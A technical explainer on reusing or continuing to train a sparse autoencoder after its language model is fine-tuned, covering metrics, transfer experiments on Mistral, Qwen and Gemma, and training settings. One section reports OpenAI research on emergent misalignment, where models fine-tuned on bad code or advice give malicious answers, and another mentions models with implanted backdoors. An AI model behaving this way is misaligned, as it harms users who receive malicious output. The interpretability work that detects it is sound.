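# Fine-Tuning an Existing Sparse Autoencoder on a New Model's Activations Instead of Retraining

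## Sparse autoencoders and what happens when their model is fine-tuned

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that researchers train on the internal activity of a large language model to break that activity into parts a person can read. It is a standard tool of mechanistic interpretability, the branch of AI research that studies how a model computes its output. Each autoencoder is fitted to one particular language model. However, developers usually train a language model further, for example to hold conversations, and this changes the activity that the autoencoder describes. Anyone using the autoencoder then has to decide whether to keep it, adapt it or train a new one.

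### Activations, the residual stream and neurons

A language model receives text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that usually runs to thousands. The vector then passes through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Neither block replaces the vector. Each adds its output to it, so that the vector after layer $\ell$ is a running sum, as Barez, Wu and colleagues set out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field:

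$$h_\ell = h_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{\ell} \left(\text{Attn}_k + \text{MLP}_k\right)$$

Here $h_0$ is the vector for the token itself. Researchers call the running sum the residual stream. An activation is the vector at one place in the network for one token in one text.

The hidden units in each MLP are called neurons. Early work on image models suggested that one neuron can respond to several concepts, which makes a network harder to read. The most famous example was a neuron that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation for such "polysemantic" neurons is superposition. A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ directions at right angles to each other, but far more that are nearly at right angles. A network can therefore store more concepts than it has dimensions, with a little interference between them, and each neuron helps represent many concepts.

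In 2026 several researchers disputed this account of neurons. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of units as an autoencoder's latents. Counting positive and negative activations separately, Cammarata estimated in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that roughly 90% of neurons in the open model Qwen3-32B have one main job. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons contribute to the output instead of what makes them fire. They found a neuron contributing two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% of sampled cases or fewer. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI*, Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, thought Cammarata's test for a single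 meaning was too loose and called the essay "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability".

If individual neurons are the right units for understanding MLPs, someone who studies only MLPs may need no autoencoder and so has none to update. An MLP applies its nonlinear function to each hidden unit separately, which gives the individual units a meaning. The residual stream is harder to interpret because no operation singles out its coordinates, so a concept can lie along any direction. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, also expects superposition in the residual stream but not in the neurons. Most of the autoencoders that people have transferred between models read the residual stream.

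### The encoder, the decoder and the training loss

Take an activation $\mathbf{x}$ of $n$ numbers. The autoencoder has $M$ units called latents, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and it consists of two functions:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \sigma(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}\mathbf{f} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder gives each latent a strength, which is zero for nearly all of them. The decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per active latent, each multiplied by its strength. So each latent has a row in $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}$ that determines when it fires and a column in $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ that it adds to the reconstruction. The columns of $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$ make up the dictionary.

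The function $\sigma$ keeps most latents at zero, and three versions are common. ReLU sets negative values to zero. TopK keeps the $K$ largest values and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the others unchanged. Each latent has its own threshold, which is learned during training.

TopK and JumpReLU make it easier than ReLU does to choose which latents fire without distorting how strongly they fire, as a two-dimensional example shows. Let three latents have the directions $(1, 0)$, $(0, 1)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, let the encoder rows equal the directions, and let the activation be $(1.2, 1.6)$, twice the third direction. Before $\sigma$, and with zero biases, the latents have the values 1.2, 1.6 and 2.0. TopK with $K = 1$ and JumpReLU with thresholds of 1.8 both keep only the 2.0 and reconstruct the activation perfectly. ReLU leaves all three on. It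 needs a bias of −1.6 to turn off the first two, and if the third latent has the same bias, its strength drops to 0.4, a fifth of its correct value.

Training adjusts the weights to minimise a loss with two terms:

$$\mathcal{L} = \|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2 + \lambda\, S(\mathbf{f})$$

The first term is the squared error of the reconstruction. The second is a penalty for using many latents, and $\lambda$ sets its weight relative to the error. Ideally $S$ would count the active latents, but a count is flat except where it jumps, so it provides no useful gradient for training. Early autoencoders used the sum of the strengths instead (the L1 penalty), which also pushes all strengths down. Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024), in *Gemma Scope*, penalised the count itself and used an approximate gradient to train the JumpReLU thresholds. TopK needs no penalty because $K$ already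 fixes the count.

### L0, variance unexplained and loss added

Researchers judge an autoencoder mostly by three numbers. One is L0, the average number of latents active on a token. If three tokens activate 40, 50 and 75 latents, L0 is 55.

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the squared reconstruction error divided by the squared error from always guessing the mean activation. Suppose two tokens have the activations $(3, 1)$ and $(1, 3)$. Their mean is $(2, 2)$, and guessing it gives a squared error of 2 for each. An autoencoder that returns $(3, 1.4)$ and $(1.2, 3)$ has squared errors of 0.16 and 0.04, or 0.10 on average, so its FVU is 0.10 / 2 = 0.05.

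Loss added measures how much worse the language model predicts the next token when the reconstruction replaces the real activation and the remaining layers run on it. The loss on a token is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct token. If that probability is 0.25 with the real activation and 0.20 with the reconstruction, the loss rises from 1.39 to 1.61, so the loss added is 0.22.

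FVU and loss added can disagree, because FVU weights every direction by its variance, while loss added depends on how much later layers use a direction for prediction. For example, a fine-tuned model's activations might have a total variance of 100, with 80 along directions that matter for the next token and 20 along new directions that hardly affect it. An old autoencoder that misses 4 of the 80 and all of the 20 has an FVU of 0.24. One trained on the new model might miss 4 of the 80 and 2 of the 20, for an FVU of 0.06. The old autoencoder is four times worse on FVU but almost the same on loss added. Someone who wants to find out what fine-tuning put into the model would care about the 18 units of variance that only the new autoencoder captures, even though they barely affect loss added. Lieberum and colleagues offered a similar explanation, as a guess they did not test, when autoencoders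 from the base version of Google's Gemma 2 9B did nearly as well on its chat version as purpose-built ones by loss added, but less well by FVU.

The reverse also occurred in the same release. FVU was roughly comparable for autoencoders on the residual stream, MLP outputs and attention outputs, but loss added was consistently higher on the residual stream. Lieberum and colleagues attribute this to the residual stream being the only channel between earlier and later layers, whereas an MLP's output is a small part of that stream, so even a large error in it changes the stream only slightly.

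None of these numbers reaches zero, even on the model the autoencoder was trained on. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained three autoencoders on the middle layer of Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet. L0 was below 300 and the reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance, so FVU could be as high as 0.35. Since the old autoencoder was already an approximation, its owner needs to know how much worse the approximation has become after fine-tuning.

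### What a dictionary costs

Training compute grows with the number of latents times the number of training steps. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues trained their smallest autoencoders (about 16,000 latents) on 4 billion tokens, the largest (about a million latents) on 16 billion, and all the others on 8 billion. They report 45 milliseconds per batch for an autoencoder with 131,000 latents on eight of Google's TPUv3 chips. At their batch size of 4,096 tokens, a single run on 8 billion tokens would take about a day.

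Training a set of autoencoders is expensive because there are many of them and because their training data must be generated and stored. The main release has more than 400 autoencoders, covering every layer of two models at three places per layer, or over 2,000 counting versions with different sparsity. The project took more than 20% of the computing power used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Each training example is an activation, produced by running the language model over text. Eight billion activations from a single place in Gemma 2 9B fill about 100 tebibytes of disk. The project stored about 20 pebibytes in all, because keeping activations for weeks cost much less than generating them twice. Fine-tuning the language model changes its activations, so the stored ones no longer match. For the chat version of Gemma 2 9B, the same team trained autoencoders at only three layers, compared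 with all 42 for the base version.

Part of the money spent training a sparse autoencoder is wasted on dead latents, which never or almost never fire. Templeton and colleagues counted a latent as dead if it did not fire over a sample of 10 million tokens. They found that 2% of latents were dead in their autoencoder with 1 million latents, 35% in the one with 4 million, and 65% in the one with 34 million (about 22 million latents). Poor initial weights or too strong a sparsity penalty early in training can cause this. According to Barez and colleagues, latents can also die because others have already captured the common patterns, leaving them little to improve.

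A sparse autoencoder's latents also need labels. Training produces only numbered directions, so a person or another language model has to read the texts on which each latent fires and propose what it stands for. The proposed labels then need checking. To test the label "Golden Gate Bridge" on latent 31,164,353 of their largest autoencoder, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus grade roughly 1,000 of the latent's activations against a rubric. At that standard, a dictionary of 131,000 latents would need about 131 million gradings. Few owners will be so thorough, but even a quicker labelling run has to cover every latent.

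The latents of a new dictionary have to be labeled again, because their numbering depends on the random starting weights. If latent 31,164,353 responds to bridges in one autoencoder, the latent with that number in a second autoencoder need not. Matching latents by their direction recovers only some of the labels. Barez and colleagues report that often fewer than half of the latents stay the same when researchers train twice on the same data with different random seeds. An owner who has built a monitor or published findings based on particular latents could lose those as well.

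### What fine-tuning does to the old autoencoder

Developers first train a language model to predict the next token in a very large body of text. This produces a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Fine-tuning is further training on a smaller, more selective dataset, usually starting from the base model's weights. Fine-tuning on conversations and on judgements of which replies are better produces a chat model, also called an instruction-tuned model.

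Fine-tuning a language model changes its autoencoder's inputs in two ways but leaves the encoder and decoder unchanged. The model's weights are different, so the same sentence now produces a different activation. The text is different too, since a chat model mostly processes dialogues with special markers around each turn, a format that may be rare in the base model's training text.

In the toy case above, suppose that fine-tuning moves the activation from $(1.2, 1.6)$ to $(1.0, 1.4)$. The activation keeps almost exactly the same direction but becomes slightly shorter. The third latent's value falls from 2.0 to 1.72, below its threshold of 1.8. With JumpReLU, no latent fires, so the autoencoder misses a concept that is still there. With TopK, the third latent still fires and the reconstruction is nearly right. The JumpReLU failure is a calibration error, which a small adjustment of the threshold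 fixes. That adjustment is not enough if fine-tuning has given the model a direction that the dictionary lacks. The autoencoder then either leaves out that part of the activation, which raises FVU, or approximates it with many poorly fitting latents, which raises L0 and makes the result harder to read.

How much of each occurs is an empirical question, but there is some reason to expect more of the first, because fine-tuning starts from a network that already works. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron in several fine-tuned models with the same neuron in the base model, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons acquired in pretraining. Their models had narrow implanted behaviours such as backdoors, so the finding may not extend to the much broader training that produces a chat model.

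"Fine-tuning" can refer to training either the language model or the autoencoder. In *Gemma Scope 2*, for instance, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe finetuning their autoencoders on instruction-tuned models. Here, "fine-tuning" always refers to the language model, and "continued training" means training the autoencoder further from its existing weights.

After a model is fine-tuned, the owner of its autoencoder has four options. The first is to apply the autoencoder to the new model with its weights unchanged. The second is to continue training it on the new model's activations, in the hope that a short run will correct the errors and leave the labels valid. The third is to train a new autoencoder from random weights, which means repeating both the training and the labeling. The fourth is to freeze the old autoencoder's latents and add new ones for whatever they fail to reconstruct.

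## Using the base model's autoencoder unchanged

Running the old autoencoder unchanged on the new model requires no training, and each latent keeps its label. It also makes versions of a model easy to compare. If a latent fires twice as strongly on the same text after the language model is fine-tuned, the cause must lie in the language model, because the autoencoder is the same in both measurements. If the autoencoder is trained further, the difference could also come from a change in the latent itself.

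On most models tested, the old dictionary preserves the model's predictions nearly as well as a new one does. It reconstructs the activations somewhat less well.

### Mistral, Qwen and the first Gemma

In July 2024, Connor Kissane, Robert Krzyzanowski, Arthur Conmy and Neel Nanda studied the base and chat versions of three open models: Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma v1 2B. For each pair, they trained one autoencoder on the base model and one on the chat model, using the residual stream at the same middle layer. The training text for both came from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and code. They then applied each autoencoder to the other model's activations. The table gives the results on the chat models, measured on 50,000 to 100,000 tokens of the Pile, excluding a small set of outlier activations.

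| Chat model | Autoencoder trained on | L0 | Loss added | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | chat model | 101 | 0.08 | 0.31 |
| Mistral-7B | base model | 126 | 0.10 | 0.39 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | chat model | 27 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B | base model | 18 | 0.24 | 0.41 |
| Gemma v1 2B | chat model | 60 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| Gemma v1 2B | base model | 219 | 6.99 | 16.0 |

On Mistral, the base autoencoder is only 0.02 worse on loss added, although it uses 25 more latents per token and explains 8 percentage points less of the variance. It clearly fails on Gemma v1 2B.

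In the Qwen rows, the base autoencoder reconstructs much less of the variance, with fewer latents, yet it damages the predictions less. This is probably because the chat model is bad at predicting this kind of text. Its loss on the Pile is 2.99 without an autoencoder, compared with 2.29 for the base model. A base dictionary that drops part of what fine-tuning added may push the chat model back towards its base version, which predicts web text better. On user prompts, the base autoencoder even lowered Qwen's loss, from 4.20 to 3.69. Lieberum and colleagues sometimes saw the loss fall on user prompts with Gemma 2 9B too, and pointed out that chat training does not teach a model to predict what users write. So loss added can make a base autoencoder look better than it is when the chat model did not write the text.

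Rollouts avoid this problem. Kissane and colleagues had the chat version of Mistral answer about 50 instructions and inserted the autoencoders only at the positions of the reply. The loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the chat autoencoder and to 0.49 with the base one. The geometric mean probability the model gave its own next token fell from about 0.85 to 0.63 and 0.61, respectively. For Qwen, the loss rose from 0.62 to 1.20 with the chat autoencoder and 1.31 with the base one. Both autoencoders increase the loss a lot, and little of the increase comes from training on the base model instead of the chat model.

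However, the chat autoencoders in this experiment were also trained on the Pile, not on conversations, so they are a weak standard of comparison. An autoencoder trained on the chat model's activations from real chats might have outperformed the base one by more.

### Outlier activations and unusually large weight changes

The table leaves out a few activations that the base autoencoders reconstruct extremely badly. They make up about 0.2% of tokens in each of the three chat models. For Mistral, 53% are start-of-sequence tokens and 46% are newlines. For Qwen, all of them fall within the first ten positions of a text.

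When Kissane and colleagues included these tokens, the base autoencoder's FVU on the chat version of Mistral rose from 0.39 to 0.68, and its mean squared error rose from 1,327 to 724,350. Roughly one token in 450 therefore accounts for more than 99% of the error. On Qwen, the FVU reached 2.6, which is much worse than always guessing the mean activation, and loss added rose from 0.24 to 0.70.

Delisle and Tan (2026) report in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* that early MLPs write such values into a few dimensions of the residual stream, which creates attention sinks. These are tokens that draw attention from other positions almost regardless of content. This probably explains why Kissane and colleagues saw errors cascade. If the autoencoder reconstructs the first token wrongly, every later token that attends to it receives a wrong input.

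Skipping these positions loses little if the goal is only to read latents, since the values there often hardly depend on the text. A researcher running the model on reconstructions can keep the original activations at these positions. Kissane and colleagues did not think filtering was enough, so they also removed the problem on Mistral by continuing training for 5 million tokens.

Filtering did not help with Gemma v1 2B. The base autoencoder raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12, not far from the 12.45 that results from replacing the activation with zeros. The opposite swap was worse. In the base model, the chat autoencoder activated 6,928 latents per token, and the loss reached 98. Kissane and colleagues called the model "unusually cursed". Tom Lieberum found that its base and chat weights differ far more than those of other base and chat pairs, so anyone with both sets of weights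 can look for this kind of problem before running an autoencoder.

### Gemma 2

Gemma 2 did not have this problem. For comparison, Lieberum and colleagues trained a few autoencoders on the chat version of Gemma 2 9B. They used the same documents as for the base model but put the chat version's user marker before each document and its reply marker after it. They then generated 1,024 replies from the chat model and ran both kinds of autoencoder on them. The base model's autoencoders added almost as little loss as those trained on the chat model, but the gap in FVU was wider. The loss result is more convincing than the one for Qwen on the Pile because the chat model wrote the test text itself.

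Their explanation is that fine-tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had and adds some chat-specific ones with little effect on next-token prediction. The numbers also fit a more mundane explanation, in which the base dictionary has all the right directions but reconstructs some of them less accurately where the error has little effect on later layers. Comparing two averages cannot distinguish between these explanations. It also matters that the chat autoencoders were again trained on ordinary documents with chat markers attached.

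Lieberum and colleagues also tried rescaling the chat model's activations so that their average norm matched the base model's. If fine-tuning had only made every activation a little shorter or longer, this would have brought latents back to the correct side of their thresholds. Instead, L0 fell and the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction got very slightly worse. A uniform change of scale therefore doesn't explain the gap on Gemma 2 9B, though changes that differ between directions might.

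### Separating the change of text from the change of model

Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Drift*, measured separately how much the new text and the new weights each harm the reconstruction. They covered six models (Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B and 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B) at about 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through the layers. On each base model they trained TopK autoencoders with 65,536 latents, 100 of them active per token, on 2 billion tokens of web text. Then they measured FVU in three settings:

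1. the base model on web text
2. the base model on chat text, taken from a collection of a million user conversations
3. the chat model on the same chat text

Switching from web text to chat text raised FVU by about 5 points, and switching from the base model to the chat model added another 2 to 3. Autoencoders trained directly on the chat models, using real chats, beat the transferred ones by about 9 points. These chat autoencoders were trained on only 0.5 billion tokens, so the gap might have been larger with equal training.

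Taken at face value, the results imply that most of the deterioration is not caused by fine-tuning, because it would also occur if the unmodified base model processed conversations. This supports keeping the original autoencoder, but it also means that training it on better-chosen text might have prevented much of the loss.

The split varies, though. Kissane and colleagues kept the text the same and changed only the model, and the base autoencoder's FVU still rose by 7 points on Mistral and by 15 on Qwen 1.5 0.5B. Those autoencoders used an L1 penalty and no fixed number of active latents, so they may have been more sensitive to small shifts in strength than TopK ones. The split can also depend on the order of the changes. Galichin and colleagues changed the text first, and changing the model first could have given a different result.

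Qwen2.5 was an exception, with hardly any deterioration in any setting. Galichin and colleagues put this down to the large amount of conversation in the training data of Qwen's base models. Outlier activations offer a less welcome explanation. Delisle and Tan found that 99.9% of the variance in a middle layer of Qwen2.5-7B lies along a single direction, which autoencoders reconstruct almost perfectly. If $w$ is that direction's share of the variance, then

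$$\text{FVU}_{\text{total}} = w\,\text{FVU}_{\text{direction}} + (1-w)\,\text{FVU}_{\text{rest}}$$

and a large $w$ hides errors everywhere else. Their own autoencoders for this model explained 99.96% of the total variance while missing 33% of the variance outside the one direction.

Leaving out the first position of each text mostly solves this for Llama-3.1-8B, where the direction's share drops from 97% to 3%, but for Qwen2.5-7B the share stays at 99.7%. Galichin and colleagues left out only start- and end-of-sequence tokens, so their Qwen figures may still be affected. If the base dictionary missed 33% of the remaining variance on the base model and 66% on the chat model, then with $w$ at 0.997, total FVU would rise only from 0.001 to 0.002, and the transfer would look perfect. The flat Qwen2.5 results are therefore weak evidence for or against transfer. The Gemma 2 comparison is more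 reliable, because FVU for the released Gemma Scope autoencoders hardly changes when Delisle and Tan exclude the dominant direction.

### Do the same latents fire?

Kissane and colleagues thought that transfer works because base and chat activations are very similar. Galichin and colleagues consider this explanation incomplete. They ran the base and chat versions of each model on the same 10 million tokens of web text and kept the tokens where the two activations had a cosine similarity below 0.9. The median share of such tokens across models was 13% to 17%, depending on depth. If similarity alone explained transfer, the base autoencoder should do badly on these tokens.

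Their first measure, the explained ratio, compares two errors:

$$\text{ER} = \frac{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, \text{SAE}(x_{\text{chat}}))}{\text{MSE}(x_{\text{chat}},\, x_{\text{base}})}$$

The ratio is the autoencoder's reconstruction error on the chat activation divided by the error from using the base model's activation as the guess. A ratio below 1 means the autoencoder captures something about the chat activation that the base activation lacks. The ratio ranged from 0.3 to 0.7.

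The second measure, the intersection ratio, compares the sets of latents that fire on the same token in the two models:

$$\text{IR} = \frac{|f_{\text{base}} \cap f_{\text{chat}}|}{|f_{\text{base}} \cup f_{\text{chat}}|}$$

The ratio ranged from 0.1 to 0.5. With 100 active latents in each set, about 18 latents fire in both models at a ratio of 0.1, and about 67 at 0.5.

Galichin and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning creates few new concepts but changes when and how strongly existing latents fire, which they call feature drift. In a case study of refusal, they found existing latents that respond more to harmful requests in the chat model than in the base model and help control whether the chat model refuses.

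The low intersection ratio shows that a different set of latents can describe the chat model's activation, but it probably overstates the change. TopK keeps exactly 100 latents, so a weak latent that drops from 100th to 101st place counts as much as a strong one that disappears. A useful baseline would be the overlap between two equally dissimilar activations from the same model.

A low explained ratio is only weak evidence that the autoencoder captures new concepts. Suppose the base and chat activations on some token differ by a squared distance of 10, of which 7 lies along directions in the dictionary and 3 along a new direction. An autoencoder that reconstructs the old directions perfectly and misses the new one completely has an error of 3, so its ratio is 3/10, or 0.3. This equals the best value in the reported range, even though the dictionary captured nothing new. Selecting tokens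 on which the two models differ strongly also makes the denominator large, which helps any reasonable autoencoder score below 1.

There is good evidence that fine-tuning reuses the base model's directions extensively, but little evidence that it only reuses them. On the 83% or more of tokens where the two models' activations are similar, that similarity may be enough to explain why the base model's autoencoder still works.

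### Models fine-tuned for mathematics, code and bad advice

Many model owners fine-tune for a single task, and the result varies by model in that case too. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders (SAEs) transfer across base and finetuned language models?*, Kutsyk and colleagues applied a public autoencoder for the base Mistral-7B to MetaMath, a version of Mistral fine-tuned on mathematics problems. They also applied one for the base Gemma v1 2B to a version of Gemma fine-tuned on Python code.

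The old autoencoder worked well on MetaMath. Loss added was 0.16, compared with 0.15 on the base model, although FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.42. Kutsyk and colleagues also sampled up to 1,000 latents and correlated each one's activation strengths in the two models over the same tokens. The average correlation was 0.96. The autoencoder did much worse on the Python model, where loss added rose from 0.51 to 4.21, FVU exceeded 11, and the average correlation was 0.39. About a tenth of the sampled latents still had a correlation above 0.8, which might be noise.

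The Python model was fine-tuned from the chat version of Gemma v1 2B, on which transfer had already failed, so its autoencoder had to transfer across two rounds of fine-tuning. Comparing it with the mathematics model therefore doesn't show that fine-tuning on code hurts transfer more. Kutsyk and colleagues also tested both models on the autoencoders' original training text, not on mathematics or code. Their results measure how much of the old behaviour survived, but a model's owner will usually care more about the new task.

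They did find a warning sign to look for before using an autoencoder, which is low similarity between the two models' activations. They ran both models on the same text and averaged the cosine similarity, getting 0.96 for the Mistral pair and 0.67 for the Gemma pair. Two pairs do not establish a threshold, but the check needs no training and takes minutes.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) studied why a model fine-tuned on narrowly bad data, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, starts giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on the base model of GPT-4o, using 136 billion tokens of pretraining text. They chose the base model because they expected the representations that matter for generalisation to form during pretraining. They then applied the autoencoder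 unchanged to the finished chat model and to many fine-tuned copies of that model.

For each latent, they measured how much its average strength on a fixed set of prompts rose after fine-tuning. From the 1,000 latents with the largest rises, they selected those whose directions changed the model's behaviour most when added or subtracted. One of them, which fires on quotes from morally questionable characters in pretraining text, perfectly separated the misaligned models from the others. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. Its strength rose even when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, a level at which the ordinary misalignment test still gave 0%.

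A fixed dictionary suits this design because each latent keeps the same number in every copy, so latents can be compared directly across dozens of models. It also avoids repeating a 136-billion-token training run for each copy, which would have been impractical. The method also tolerates a mediocre fit, because Wang and colleagues subtracted one chat model's average from another's, which cancels any error the autoencoder makes equally on both.

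The researchers expected the activations to stay similar because the fine-tuning was brief and narrow. They wrote that longer training might need other tools, such as crosscoders, which learn one dictionary from two models at once. They also knew what misbehaviour they were looking for, and it was easy to provoke.

### Concepts that the base model lacked

None of these tests could rule out that fine-tuning had added a new concept, for which a frozen dictionary has no latent.

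A missing latent barely changes average scores. Suppose a new direction appears on one token in a thousand and carries a tenth of the variance on that token. Missing it adds about 0.0001 to FVU, whereas transfer typically added 0.07 or 0.08 in the experiments by Galichin and colleagues. If the direction only matters for a rare behaviour, its absence won't show up in loss added either. An autoencoder can therefore do well on every measure above and still lack the latent its user needs most.

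Searching the old latents for large changes can also miss part of what fine-tuning added. Suppose fine-tuning creates a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.6 to an old latent labelled "sarcasm". The old latent accounts for only 36% of the new direction's squared length, and its label describes the part that was already there. It could still be mistaken for the whole change, because it will fire more and adding its direction may well change behaviour. The steering experiments by Wang and colleagues are good evidence that their latents affect misalignment, but they don't establish whether those latents make up the whole change.

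Any new concepts would show up in the 9-point gap between the transferred and chat-trained autoencoders, but that gap also includes conversational patterns that the base model already represented and the first autoencoder rarely saw. Analysing the difference between the models directly can help separate the two. *Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K K, 2026) does this for low-rank adaptation, a common method that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. Subtracting the base model's activation from the adapted model's isolates the adapter's contribution to the residual stream. An owner can also run the old autoencoder on both models and read the texts on which its error grew most after fine-tuning.

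## Continuing to train the autoencoder on the new model

Continued training uses the ordinary training loop, but some settings have to change because they are designed for random starting weights and can damage weights that already work. In the first published test, in July 2024, Kissane and colleagues trained a base autoencoder for Mistral-7B on 5 million more tokens, which brought it close to one trained from scratch on 800 million. Google later used the method for all the chat autoencoders in Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025.

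### Loading and rescaling the old weights

The new training run starts with copies of the existing autoencoder's encoder, decoder, biases and any thresholds, so each latent keeps its number. *Stage-Wise Model Diffing* (Bricken, Mishra-Sharma and colleagues) uses this consistent numbering to track how latents change between versions of a model.

Published weights often need converting before training can resume. During training, developers usually divide all activations by a constant $C$, because raw norms can differ by orders of magnitude between layers and the same learning rate would not suit them all. Before release, they fold $C$ into the weights so that users can feed in raw activations, as Lieberum and colleagues did for Gemma Scope.

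Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026), in *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, had to reverse the step. They continued training Gemma Scope autoencoders on versions of Gemma 2 2B that they had fine-tuned to detect AI-written text. They did not know the original constant, so they measured a new one on their own activations:

$$C = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\mathbf{x}_i\|_2^2}$$

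They then converted the released values, marked here with a prime:

$$\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} = \frac{\mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}}}{C}, \qquad \boldsymbol\theta = \frac{\boldsymbol\theta'}{C}, \qquad \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}} = \frac{\mathbf{b}'_{\text{enc}}}{C} + \mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\frac{\mathbf{b}'_{\text{dec}}}{C}$$

Here $\boldsymbol\theta$ holds the JumpReLU thresholds. The encoder bias has an extra term because, during training, Gemma Scope subtracts the decoder bias from each activation before encoding it. The two weight matrices stay the same.

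For any value of $C$, the converted autoencoder fires the same latents as before, with all strengths divided by $C$. For example, with $C = 2$, the earlier toy activation $(1.2, 1.6)$ becomes $(0.6, 0.8)$. For the latent with direction $(0.6, 0.8)$, the value drops from 2.0 to 1.0 and the threshold from 1.8 to 0.9, so it still fires. If the owner rescales the activation but not the threshold, the latent does not fire, because 1.0 is below 1.8.

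During training, $C$ sets the size of the reconstruction error relative to the sparsity penalty. If the owner trains on raw activations with a mean squared norm of 10,000 but uses a penalty tuned for a mean of 1, the error term is 10,000 times too large. The penalty then has almost no effect, and L0 rises.

Outlier activations can cause the opposite problem. If one token in 500 has 100 times the usual norm, the mean squared norm is about 21 times that of the ordinary tokens. Dividing by the resulting $C$ shrinks the ordinary tokens' squared errors 21-fold but doesn't change a penalty that counts active latents. Training may then turn off useful latents. Measuring $C$ without the outliers avoids this. The set-up in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), which Kissane and colleagues followed closely, uses the average norm instead of the average squared norm. In this example, the outliers would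 raise the average norm by only a fifth.

### Choosing text and collecting activations

Pretraining documents are the easiest choice of text. They activate a wide range of the old latents and make the result easy to compare with the old autoencoder, but they contain little text like a chat model's conversations. Putting chat markers around the same documents, as Lieberum and colleagues did for the first Gemma Scope, adds the format but not the conversations. Rollouts contain the chat model's own replies, but someone has to generate them, and they cover only what the prompts cover. Latents for topics outside the prompts rarely activate during training, so a narrow set of prompts also risks making the autoencoder forget those latents.

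The activations must come from the same layer, and the same place in that layer, as in the original training. Tokens from one document resemble each other, so a batch of consecutive tokens would bias the weight update towards that document. Dugan and colleagues avoided this by collecting activations in a buffer of a million tokens and shuffling it before drawing each batch. For a short run, storing all the activations is also practical, since 5 million of them take up only about 70 gigabytes at the width of Gemma 2 9B.

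The owner must also decide how to handle outlier activations. Lieberum and colleagues left out the user marker when training their chat autoencoders, because its tokens had very large norms and were the same in every document. Kissane and colleagues kept the outliers so that the autoencoder would learn to reconstruct them. Keeping them makes training less even. With a batch size of 256 and outliers at 0.2% of tokens, roughly four batches in ten contain at least one outlier, and a single outlier's squared error can exceed that of all the other tokens in the batch combined. Anthropic's set-up caps the size of the gradient, which limits how far one such batch can move the weights.

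Delisle and Tan tried a third way, removing the dominant direction from the activations before training and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards. In models where that direction dominates, the resulting autoencoders damaged the model's predictions up to 44% less at the same sparsity. However, they trained these autoencoders from scratch. An old autoencoder already has latents that together reconstruct the dominant direction (between 38 and 106 in the dictionaries they examined), and removing the direction would leave those latents with no function.

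### Setting the learning rate and the sparsity penalty

Kissane and colleagues increased the learning rate linearly to the original run's value over the first 5% of training, then reduced it to zero over the last 20%. The gradual increase protects the old weights early in the new run. The optimiser scales each update by running averages of past gradients, and at first these averages come from only a few batches, so updates at the full learning rate could push good weights in roughly random directions. The decay at the end lets the weights settle. Kissane and colleagues also reduced the batch size from 4,096 to 256, so 5 million tokens gave about 19,500 updates.

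Their other change was to apply the full sparsity penalty from the first step. Anthropic's set-up starts the penalty at zero and raises it over the first 5% of training, which gives new latents time to learn something before the penalty can turn them off. Latents in an already trained autoencoder don't need that time. Without a penalty they would fire more often, so L0 would jump and the rest of the run would have to bring it back down.

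Dugan and colleagues did keep the 10,000-step warmup from Gemma Scope, and their autoencoders still came out sparse. So a warmup isn't necessarily harmful, but it has to fit the length of the run. McDougall and colleagues used a 50,000-step warmup for Gemma Scope 2. If Kissane and colleagues had copied it, their run would have ended with the penalty at 39% of its full weight.

Gemma Scope 2 also has a penalty that controls L0 more directly. If $L$ latents are active on a token and the target is $L^\star$, the penalty is

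$$\lambda\,\frac{2}{L^\star}\,(L - L^\star)^2$$

With a target of 50, the penalty is $4\lambda$ for a token with 60 active latents and $100\lambda$ for one with 100. Unlike an ordinary sparsity penalty, it also penalizes tokens with too few active latents. This is useful if the owner wants the old and new autoencoders to have similar L0.
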